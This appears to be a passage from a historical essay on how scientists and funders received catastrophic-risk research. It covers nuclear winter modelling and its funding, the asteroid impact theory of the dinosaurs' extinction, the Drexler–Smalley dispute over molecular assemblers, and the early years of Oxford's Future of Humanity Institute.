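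The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that the only policy lesson Soviet sources drew from nuclear winter was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the idea had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. This gave American officials good reason to distrust Soviet statements about nuclear winter, but it was not evidence about how much smoke burning cities would produce.

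### Government money in the 1980s, and its disappearance

The US government at first funded research on nuclear winter through the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and several agencies ran a joint research programme. Congress held hearings and required the Pentagon to report on the subject. Some of the money paid for field experiments. In one government test, described in a column by Science Musings (1986), scientists burned 600 acres of forest and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much sunlight it blocked. A 1988 interagency study, published by the National Security Archive (2022), projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution.

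Publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987. Scouras and colleagues found no comprehensive studies from the years 1994 to 2006.

The first check is whether reception changed while the evidence did not, and the result differs for the two stages of the decline. The fall in the late 1980s followed Thompson and Schneider's reappraisal, so new evidence may explain part of it. The stop in the 1990s did not follow any refutation, since the latest models still produced severe cooling. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and governments thought a large nuclear war much less likely. This gave them a sensible reason to spend less on studying its effects, so academic prejudice need not have been involved.

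That explanation works less well for later decades. India and Pakistan expanded their arsenals, North Korea built nuclear weapons, and US-Russian relations worsened, yet official interest stayed low. Scouras and colleagues attribute this to several causes: the science was still uncertain, nobody had agreed on a practical policy, and some officials found it convenient to dismiss the subject because some of its early advocates had opposed nuclear weapons.

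### A revival paid for by philanthropists

Robock and Toon led the revival of nuclear winter research. In 2007 they and their colleagues published studies of a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found that it would cool the world by about 1.25°C for several years and cut rainfall by about a tenth. The National Science Foundation supported this work, but through grants not specifically for nuclear winter.

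Robock and Toon have complained that US agencies refused to fund them to study the subject directly. The funding record is consistent with this, but the agencies may have doubted the science, disliked the politics or thought that the question belonged to another agency. The applicants' account alone isn't enough to establish which reason applied, though referees' reports would help.

Private money then replaced public money. Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* (2017) records a grant of $2,982,206 over three years. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, said the money would mainly pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy gave another $3 million in 2020, and the Future of Life Institute,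 an existential-risk charity, added about $1 million in 2022.

These grants kept a small field alive and trained people who might otherwise have worked on something else. They also concentrated the money on one group. Robock and Toon were the obvious people to fund, since hardly anyone else was doing the work. But a funder who wanted to check their results would also have wanted independent teams to model the fires. The next dispute was about that modelling.

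### The dispute with Los Alamos

In 2018, modellers led by Jon Reisner at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory examined the kind of war between India and Pakistan that Toon, Robock and others had studied. An earlier team led by Michael Mills had found that such a war would cool the Earth by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after about five years. Reisner's team used the same war scenario and climate model as Mills's, but none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

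The teams disagreed about how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere. Reisner's group simulated a burning urban area in detail and found that little soot reached that height. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was unlike a mass fire in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. They argued that with more fuel, a firestorm could develop, in which the heat draws in winds from every side and drives smoke much higher. The question is partly empirical, because the answer depends on how much burnable material these cities contain per square kilometre.

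In 2020, modellers at Livermore found a larger effect on the climate than Reisner's team had, though it did not last as long as Mills's team had calculated. They also tested how the height of the smoke changed with the amount of fuel.

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) attributes much of this disagreement to institutional interest. He observes that university scientists and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have questioned it. Those laboratories benefit from the capability to launch a first strike, and the case for that capability is weaker if even a successful strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. He also complains that the weapons scientists do not collaborate with their civilian colleagues, who learn of the work from conferences and publications.

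Ross's argument bears on the second check, whether different communities treated similar evidence differently. They did to some extent, but the split is less tidy than he suggests. Livermore's scientists broadly agreed with TTAPS in 1983, and their successors did not side with Los Alamos in 2020. Thompson and Schneider, who did the most damage to the original claims, worked at a civilian centre. Ross also relies on a Los Alamos scientist's answer to a question in 2023, which urged researchers to be even-handed because of the implications for national security. The answer suggests that the scientist was thinking about strategy, but it can't show that this altered a simulation.

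Civilian researchers have interests too. Several of their papers end with calls to abolish nuclear weapons, and their recent funders were already worried about global catastrophes. Running each team's fire assumptions through the other's models would settle the matter.

### The National Academies' report of 2025

The US National Academies recommended something similar in June 2025, in a study Congress had ordered in its defence legislation for 2021. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which outcome to expect from each scenario.

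The committee found large uncertainties at every step, especially in the fires. Modern cities contain different materials from the ones that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how rubble would burn compared with standing buildings. Many earlier studies also assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, more than exist today. The committee concluded that researchers had done too little modelling and testing of the models. It proposed a series of comparison projects in which different teams run their models on the same agreed inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades.

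The National Academies carried out the study under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members at the launch advised researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the range of possible outcomes. A careful statistician would give the same advice, although a suspicious reader might see the sponsor's influence in it. The committee did not endorse the reassuring Los Alamos result, and it asked for much more research on a subject that the government had neglected for thirty years.

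A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, while the United States abstained.

### Sagan and the National Academy of Sciences

People often cite Sagan's failure to enter the National Academy of Sciences as proof that scientists punished him for speaking out. He was up for election in 1992, but a member challenged him. Members debated his record at the annual meeting, and he did not win enough votes. Keay Davidson recounts the episode in his biography *Carl Sagan* (1999). In 1994 the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for using science for the public good.

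The reason for the vote has to be inferred, because the Academy keeps its elections confidential and a member could vote against Sagan without explaining why. The third check, on the reasons that decision-makers recorded at the time, is therefore little help here. The biologist Lynn Margulis, Sagan's former wife and a member of the Academy, wrote to him that jealousy had kept him out. She was well placed to hear what members were saying, but she was also on his side. Some opponents argued that his research was not good enough.

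Members might have held several things against Sagan besides nuclear winter. Harvard had refused him tenure in 1968, fifteen years before the *Parade* article, and his television series *Cosmos* had made him famous in 1980. He had also made a public mistake shortly before the vote. When Iraqi forces threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, he warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The wells burned for months, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and the disruption did not occur. Sagan later listed this among his errors. Members who already thought him too quick to predict disaster could now cite it, although scattered oil wells are a poor test of what a burning city would do.

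Other scientists who worked on nuclear winter did not suffer in the same way. Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research on the ozone layer. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, at the height of the dispute. Toon has received medals from the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society, according to a biography on the site of the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Robock edits *Reviews of Geophysics* and has chaired the Geophysical Union's college of fellows, according to his web page, *Alan Robock*. These are only the scientists who stayed visible, and others may have left the subject quietly. Still, their careers suggest that working on nuclear winter did not by itself ruin a scientist's standing. Sagan differed from them mainly in his fame and his campaigning.

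### Does popularity damage a scientist's career?

The "Sagan effect", named after Sagan's experience, is the idea that the better known a scientist is to the public, the less colleagues think of the scientist's research. The phrase covers both the claim that popularisers do less or worse research and the separate claim that colleagues assume they do and hold it against them.

Michael Shermer examined the claim about research in *This View of Science* (2002), an article mainly about the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. He counted publications and found that famous popularisers, including Sagan, had published about as much as other eminent scientists. His count did not measure the quality of the papers, and people who become both eminent and famous are probably unusually productive to begin with.

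In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) studied a much larger sample of several thousand researchers, from many disciplines, at France's national research organisation, the CNRS. They used records of the researchers' publications, promotions, and activities such as popular science, teaching and work with industry. Researchers who did more of these activities were also more active academically. The activities had almost no effect on their promotion.

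This is fairly strong evidence against a general penalty for talking to the public, at least in France. It doesn't show that outreach improves research, since energetic people may do more of everything. The comparison with Sagan is also not very close. Most of the French researchers were giving public talks or helping journalists, and CNRS scientists generally have permanent posts. Very few can have been television stars who warned that their government's defence policy might kill everyone. To measure the penalty for that, a study would have to compare scientists who made contested political warnings with equally productive colleagues in the same field who kept quiet.

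## Asteroid impacts and molecular nanotechnology, 1980 to 2006: one risk accepted, one excluded

Brian Toon worked on the dust from asteroid impacts before he helped calculate how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1980 a team led by a physicist claimed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, which annoyed many dinosaur palaeontologists. In 1981 Eric Drexler, a young engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He later warned that such machines could destroy life on Earth.

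Both ideas came from outsiders, but they fared very differently. By the end of 2005, the US Congress had ordered NASA to find most of the asteroids large enough to devastate a region. The government was also spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, but hardly any of it went to the kind Drexler had proposed.

### A layer of clay with too much iridium

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel studied a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, that marks the end of the Cretaceous period about 66 million years ago, when roughly 70% of species died out. To find out how long the clay had taken to settle, they measured its iridium. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank into the core with the iron when the planet was young, but meteorites contain much more. Meteorite dust falls at a fairly steady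 rate, so the amount of iridium should show how many years the layer took to form.

They found about 30 times the normal background level, far more than a steady fall of dust could explain. Clay of the same age in Denmark had about 160 times the background level. The team first suspected a nearby exploding star, and in an early test they seemed to find the plutonium it would have left. That result was wrong, and they instead proposed an asteroid, whose size they could estimate from the clay.

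1. At Gubbio, the layer held about 8 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre. If it covered the whole Earth, it held about 41,000 tonnes.

2. Some meteorites contain about half a part per million of iridium, so 41,000 tonnes of it would come from about 82 billion tonnes of asteroid.

3. The team assumed that only about 22% of the debris had spread around the world, a figure they took from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. That raised the total to about 370 billion tonnes.

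4. A ball of loosely packed rock with that mass would be about 7 kilometres across.

Other methods produced somewhat different results, and the published estimate was 10 kilometres, plus or minus 4. Luis Alvarez still gave a figure of about 10 kilometres in *Mass Extinctions Caused by Large Bolide Impacts*, a 1986 talk to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

The team thought dust had blocked the sunlight for several years, killing plants and then the animals that ate them. According to Brysse's history thesis on the dispute, *‘Off-Limits to No One’?* (2003), Toon showed at a 1981 conference in Utah that the dust would have settled within months, and the team accepted his figure.

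### What the palaeontologists objected to

Discover's *The Day Everything Died* quotes a palaeontologist who remembered "instant ridicule and derision" from most geologists and palaeontologists. William Glen, who wrote a history of the debate, also describes a generally sceptical reception, but he adds that research programmes formed almost overnight as scientists from distant disciplines redirected their careers. The speed and number of these moves show that not everyone thought the subject ridiculous.

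The best-known critic was William Clemens, a palaeontologist at the Alvarezes' own university, Berkeley. He complained that their paper had failed to separate the claim that an asteroid had hit the Earth from the claim that the impact had caused the extinctions. The fourteen-page paper gave only two-thirds of a page to the biological effects and did not discuss the known fossil record.

Clemens had spent much of his career on the Hell Creek rocks of Montana, the only place where anyone had studied in detail how land animals fared across the boundary. The last dinosaur fossils there seemed to lie two or three metres below the iridium, so he thought the dinosaurs had died out before the asteroid hit.

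Dinosaur fossils are so rare that the highest one found will nearly always lie below the level at which the last dinosaur died. If collectors find one fossil for every two metres of rock on average, a sudden extinction would typically leave a gap of about two metres between the highest fossil and the boundary. In 1991 a systematic search narrowed the gap to 60 centimetres. A critic replied that supporters of the impact theory still had to explain why fossils became scarcer towards the boundary.

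The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same fossils. The palaeontologists David Archibald and Laurie Bryant estimated that about 53% of the vertebrate species in eastern Montana had survived, which they thought was too many for a worldwide catastrophe. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky dropped the correction for rare species, separated the animals by habitat, and found that 90% of freshwater species had survived but only 12% of land species. This fits an impact quite well, since many freshwater animals feed on dead material and could have survived a few months without plant growth.

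The argument was often rude. Luis Alvarez, who had won a Nobel Prize, told the *New York Times* in 1988 that palaeontologists were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. Brysse thinks that vertebrate palaeontologists rejected the theory mainly because they resented such treatment and because the theory clashed with assumptions underlying their work, and that their scientific objections often disguised these reasons. She finds it too simple to blame their belief in gradual change, as many writers do, and suspects that subtler assumptions also mattered. She may be right about some palaeontologists, but their objections were reasonable at the time, and resenting physicists did not make them wrong about the fossils.

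The newcomers soon had some power of their own. Brysse cites reports that opponents of the impact theory had trouble getting papers accepted, winning grants and even being considered for jobs. One of her two sources is a book co-written by an opponent, so the complaints may be biased, but they suggest that the prejudice affected both sides.

### The survey of 1984

In 1984, Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki asked 627 scientists what they thought had caused the extinctions. Brysse calculated totals from their published percentages. Subtracting the palaeontologists from her totals gives the figures for the other scientists.

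| Answer | Palaeontologists and subscribers to *Paleobiology* (403) | Geophysicists and other geoscientists (224) |
|---|---|---|
| An impact caused the mass extinction | 14% | 21% |
| There was an impact, but something else caused the extinction | 32% | 30% |
| There was no impact | 20% | 22% |
| There was no mass extinction | 12% | 7% |
| Chose none of these | 23% | 20% |

The two groups differed less than the quarrel might suggest. The most common answer in both was that an impact had happened but had not caused the extinction. However, the right-hand column combines Americans with Polish and Soviet scientists. Among the American geophysicists, the most common answer was that the impact had caused the extinction, so country may have mattered as well as discipline.

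The scientists who studied dinosaurs and other vertebrates most closely were much more sceptical. At a meeting of vertebrate palaeontologists in October 1985, a *New York Times* journalist collected answers from 118 of the 300 people there, and only five blamed an impact for the end of the dinosaurs. Reviewers in the medical grant competition were also harshest on proposals close to their own work. Specialists may be harsher because they know more about the difficulties or because they have more to lose, and a poll can't show which.

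In *Of Asteroids and Dinosaurs* (1986), the sociologist Elisabeth Clemens studied the role of the press in the impact debate. In a later version of her argument, summarised by Brysse, she held that the whole debate had grown out of the popular question of what suddenly killed the dinosaurs. Supporters of the impact theory resisted attempts to change the question, because a more complicated one would have had less appeal. Neither newspapers nor scientific magazines took much interest in the palaeontologists' account, in which several causes worked together over a long time. Clemens described the palaeontologists' verdict on the impact theory as "both Scottish and Victorian", meaning that they thought it unproven and considered it bad manners to discuss it.

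### The crater and the comet

A crater of the right age would settle whether an impact had happened. At a conference in 1981, two geophysicists working for Mexico's state oil company reported a huge ring buried in Yucatán, but few people followed it up. In 1991 other researchers identified the ring as an impact crater about 180 kilometres wide, near the town of Chicxulub, and matched its age to that of the clay. EARTH Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?* says that this mostly ended the debate.

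All twelve palaeontologists who answered a questionnaire at scientific meetings in Washington in 1996 accepted that an impact had happened, but only six gave a plain yes when asked whether it had killed the dinosaurs. When Brysse surveyed 25 vertebrate palaeontologists in 2002 and 2003, 18 thought that gradual changes had come first and an impact had followed, while five blamed the impact alone. Both samples were very small. A large group of scientists reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that the impact was the likely cause of the extinction. In 2020 another team used climate models to compare the asteroid with the huge volcanic eruptions of the same period. They found that the asteroid was the main cause and that the eruptions may have softened the cold that followed (described on the biology blog *Why Evolution Is True*, 2020).

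The public learned about impacts from a different event, the collision of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 with Jupiter in July 1994. Astronomers around the world watched as the comet's fragments left dark marks as large as the Earth. *The Public Impact of Impacts*, a conference talk based on about 1,500 newspaper articles from 1980 to 2008, identifies 1991 to 1995 as the critical period for public opinion and gives the comet an important role. The collisions showed that large impacts still happen in the solar system, but gave little information about how often one hits the Earth.

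### Congress and the search for asteroids

Astronomers who wanted money to search for dangerous asteroids had long complained that people giggled at them. Congress first asked NASA to look into detecting asteroids in 1990, a year after one passed fairly close to the Earth. Nobody had yet published the identification of the Chicxulub crater, so Congress was not waiting for the palaeontologists to agree. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of search telescopes, but the agency did not build it.

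In the week the comet fragments hit Jupiter, the House science committee voted to tell NASA to catalogue large asteroids and comets that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA adopted the goal in 1998 and promised to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. In 2005 Congress ordered it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020.

Reception followed the evidence only in part. The crater was new evidence, and it changed scientists' minds. The comet drew more attention than it added evidence, and the committee voted while the public was watching it. But the case for searching for asteroids was already quite good. It did not depend on what had killed the dinosaurs, because astronomers could count asteroids and geologists could count craters.

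In the late 2000s NASA spent only about 4 million dollars a year on the search for near-Earth asteroids. For 2025 it requested about 277 million dollars for planetary defence, roughly 1% of its budget, much of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. NASA estimates that astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. They have found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 wider than 140 metres, so NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

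### Molecular assemblers and grey goo

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He used it for the technology that machines called molecular assemblers would make possible. An assembler would build larger objects by positioning reactive molecules so precisely that they joined only where its designers wanted. He later called the goal "molecular manufacturing", because chemists and materials scientists had begun to use "nanotechnology" for almost any work on very small structures.

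He expected such machines to be extremely productive. A moving part a million times smaller can move back and forth about a million times as often, so a factory with such parts could make far more for its weight. An assembler could also, in principle, build another assembler, so a few could become a great many.

Drexler also saw a danger in this. If an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy does the same, there will be about 69 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In *Engines of Creation* he calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials first. "Grey goo" is the name for a disaster in which replicators of this kind escape and turn living things into copies of themselves. Real replicators would multiply more slowly than Drexler calculated, because they would also need energy, run short of some materials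 and have to get rid of heat.

### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his work in nanotechnology. An article in a Caltech magazine repeats a report that he used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice.

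By September 2001 Smalley had changed his mind. In an essay for *Scientific American* he argued that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms near the reaction site, and so would need many tiny "fingers". But the fingers would be made of atoms too, and there would not be room for them all. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off. He called these the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers.

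Drexler replied in two open letters in 2003. Salon (2003) reported his complaint that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective" in changing how people saw the issue. On 1 December, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the first letter and three that followed. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, so the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours and would not need to be held one by one. Cells already do precise chemistry without fingers, using enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins).

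Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make only things that are stable in water. That would rule out silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern industry. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, he was assuming a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

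Drexler answered that his factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. He referred readers to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the calculations.

In the last letter Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move along a particular path as bonds break and form, and a simple push gives too little control over that path. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way. He ended by accusing Drexler and his colleagues of having "scared our children". Smalley had recently read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom believed in self-replicating nanobots.

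Smalley's best argument was his demand for a list of working reactions. A factory would need many different reactions, each with a very low error rate. Drexler had calculations but no working assembler, and nobody has built one since.

His argument about water was much weaker. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reproduces a letter in which Drexler said he knew of no scientist willing to endorse it. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is his side's account, but other evidence supports him. By 2004 researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction, and had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow, difficult and far from factory production, but they did not depend on water to bring the right atoms together.

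### How the funding left molecular manufacturing out

By the time of the exchange, a lot of money depended on the word "nanotechnology". The US government had set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Smalley had been one of its leading advocates. In April of that year, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* that made self-replicating machines a widely discussed danger. Smalley thought such talk threatened public support for the research. According to Drexler, Smalley had urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten them away from nanotechnology.

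President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the exchange appeared. It authorised nearly 3.7 billion dollars over four years, according to The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*. The House version of the bill had required a "Study on molecular manufacturing", according to *molecular manufacturing* (2010), a blog post sympathetic to Drexler's ideas. The final Act instead required a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together without being positioned, as water molecules do when they form ice. Critics noticed the change immediately, and Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that it could leave society unprepared.

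The same Act also ordered a study of standards for responsible development, and its listed subjects included self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* sets out both requests. Congress therefore asked for advice on handling self-replicating machines, though it had removed the question that would have covered whether anyone could build them.

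Drexler's supporters thought that Congress had been misled. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, argued in 2004 that politicians who voted for the money believed they were funding molecular manufacturing. Another article in the journal said that virtually all the money had gone to more ordinary research. The Foresight Institute said that none had gone directly to molecular manufacturing, and pointed out that none of the two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference had discussed it. Foresight wanted the money for its own cause, but it admitted that some of the funded work would probably help eventually.

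### What the National Research Council found in 2006

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, held a workshop in February 2005. Its committee considered more than the Act required, including whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives the committee's results.

The committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that it has no way to correct mistakes, so it becomes less reliable as the number of parts grows. If one joint in a million goes wrong, a device with a thousand joints will nearly always have no faults, while one with ten million will have about ten. Makers of complex objects therefore need some other process that prevents or corrects errors, and Drexler had proposed processes of this kind.

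The committee said that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that the proposed systems might achieve, and that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It did not call the proposals impossible. It placed Drexler's work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, and compared it with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on travelling into space by rocket. The comparison was more favourable than it may sound, since Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right about rockets, but the committee also mentioned studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

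It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. This was sensible advice, but the theory's supporters needed funding to run the experiments that would qualify them for it.

### Was it the chemistry or the money?

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the 2003 exchange as boundary work, in which both men tried to decide what would count as nanotechnology. They also blame the magazine that published it, *Chemical & Engineering News*. They argue that publications of this type, which are neither research journals nor ordinary newspapers, turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy. The exchange left readers to choose between a revolution and an impossibility, but the National Research Council later found that nobody could tell which was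 right.

The case for blaming money rests mainly on timing and motive. Between 1991 and 2001, Smalley went from admiring Drexler's book to dismissing its central idea, although no experiment in that time had ruled out assemblers. Over the same period he helped to win a large federal programme and came to fear that frightening stories would damage it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, observes that enthusiasts for nanotechnology often described it as a revolution when talking about its promise, but also as a modest extension of existing science.

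However, Smalley may simply have thought harder about the chemistry. *Nanosystems*, with Drexler's detailed designs, did not come out until 1992, and Smalley's opinion of those designs could differ from his opinion of Drexler's earlier popular book. The reasons he gave in public were also mostly about chemistry. The reason for the change to the Act is harder to establish, because the text of a law does not record who asked for its wording.

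Comparing disciplines also gives a mixed result. Drexler argued like an engineer, calculating what the laws of physics would allow, while Smalley argued like a chemist, asking which reactions people had made to work. Like Drexler, the scientists who first modeled a nuclear winter had no direct test, but government agencies still funded the subject for several years. However, those scientists could check parts of their models against volcanic eruptions and forest fires, while Drexler could offer only living cells and a few experiments with microscopes as evidence.

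The asteroid risk had better evidence than the risk from assemblers, and it also had more political support. NASA already built telescopes and spacecraft, so a new threat from space suited it well. Some nuclear weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, were interested in using bombs to deflect asteroids. Palaeontologists lost some prestige in the argument over the dinosaurs' extinction, but they did not have to pay for the asteroid search. Drexler had no comparable agency supporting him, and the people best placed to fund or referee his proposals were often running nanotechnology programmes that his warnings could harm. He later took a post at an Oxford institute that studied existential risks.

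The evidence was too weak to justify spending a billion dollars a year on molecular manufacturing. A small research budget was much easier to justify, since a few million dollars might have paid for the first experiments on Smalley's list of reactions.

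## Founding existential risk studies as an academic field, 2001 to 2016

In 2002, the year before Drexler and Smalley's exchange appeared, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a list of disasters that could suddenly end human history. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts. His paper gave the field the term "existential risk" and its best-known definition. Ten years later, Oxford and Cambridge each had a centre working on the subject.

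### A paper in a transhumanist journal

Earlier writers had mostly examined dangers one at a time, but Bostrom's paper, *Existential Risks*, treated them as a single class. Beard and Torres date the unified field from this paper, although they also credit the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose books on threats to human survival appeared in 1996 and 2003.

Bostrom sorted the risks by outcome. In a "bang", humanity dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into what he called posthumanity. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are futures in which posthumans appear but achieve only a narrow or decaying version of what was possible. Bostrom was a transhumanist, meaning he thought people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. A reader who did not share that ambition might reasonably ask why a long and happy future for ordinary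 humans should count as a catastrophe.

The journal that published the paper began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded both the journal and the World Transhumanist Association, which published it until 2004. In late 1998 the journal's new editor, the economist Robin Hanson, told a transhumanist mailing list that it had published two articles and needed more referees. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, it is peer-reviewed, has accepted about 20% of submissions, and welcomes subjects that many mainstream journals avoid as too speculative, radical or interdisciplinary.

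The association's founders knew they had an image problem. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom recalls that they aimed for a more "academically respectable" transhumanism, without the cultishness that some critics saw in earlier groups.

A hiring committee could fairly have discounted the 2002 paper because Bostrom had helped to found the journal that published it, though he was no longer its editor. He could also publish elsewhere. In 2003 *Philosophical Quarterly* printed his argument that people may be living in a computer simulation, and in 2005 *Nature* printed a short paper on doomsday catastrophes by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. He may never have offered the 2002 paper to a mainstream journal, so where it appeared is poor evidence that such journals would have refused it.

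### James Martin's gift to Oxford

Bostrom was by then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom met James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. Bostrom learned from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin wanted to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he made his case to the university's fundraising office. People at the institute used to say that Oxford had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner, but the details are now hazy.

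In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in its history at the time. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years. Bostrom became its director.

One of his first recruits was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede with a background in neuroscience, whom he knew from transhumanist circles. In FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls it surprising that the institute ever started. He writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these.

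The Australian figures on interdisciplinary proposals partly support Sandberg, but he is arguing from how funders usually behave rather than from actual rejected applications, and he admits some bias. Public funders did support FHI for some purposes. The European Union paid for its first major project, and the European Research Council later awarded it €2 million to study decisions under extreme uncertainty, by which time FHI had the track record it had lacked in 2005.

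Martin's interest explains why Oxford opened an institute that year much better than any discovery about human extinction does, so on the first check, the university responded to money rather than evidence. But a university can accept a gift without its academics being persuaded, and FHI's later conflict with the philosophy faculty suggests that some academics at Oxford never were.

### What FHI did to pay its way

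FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, especially of improving people's mental abilities. The topic overlapped with the group's transhumanist interests, but Sandberg describes the project partly as a way to meet the grant's requirements while protecting time for questions he and his colleagues cared about more.

Appointments were another constraint. FHI's appointment panels included members of the faculty from outside FHI, so candidates needed work that those academics could understand. According to Ough, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff at his own interview and mentioned that he could design websites.

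In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg says they felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations, and had another 32 journal papers in preparation. That is about ten journal papers per person in under two years, though some of the work may have begun before they arrived. Sandberg thinks a fair amount of what they wrote served the grants more than FHI's purpose.

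He quotes an online comment in which someone at FHI describes the trap this created. Without enough private money, researchers had to apply for academic grants, which obliged them to work on less important problems. Private donors might then see that work and decide FHI wasn't worth supporting.

From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurer Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study a weakness in the insurance industry. Insurers estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with a few catastrophe models that most of them share. If one of those models is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at once, much as banks did before the crash of 2008. The project produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI passed it on to another Oxford institute.

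According to Sandberg, FHI received 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Martin School (the Oxford body that distributed Martin's gift), 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The Martin School gave about £2.5 million in two rounds, and private donors gave almost £1 million.

These percentages leave out the European grant for the enhancement project and $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Adding the 2015 award would bring the Martin School's share below half. Until then, FHI depended heavily on one man's gift. The first round came to £1.3 million over seven years, or less than £200,000 a year.

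Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) began as the AI chapter of a book on existential risk and became a bestseller. Many AI researchers were sceptical, but donors were interested, and FHI, which had been short of money, received substantially more funding.

### Turning extinction into a problem in risk analysis

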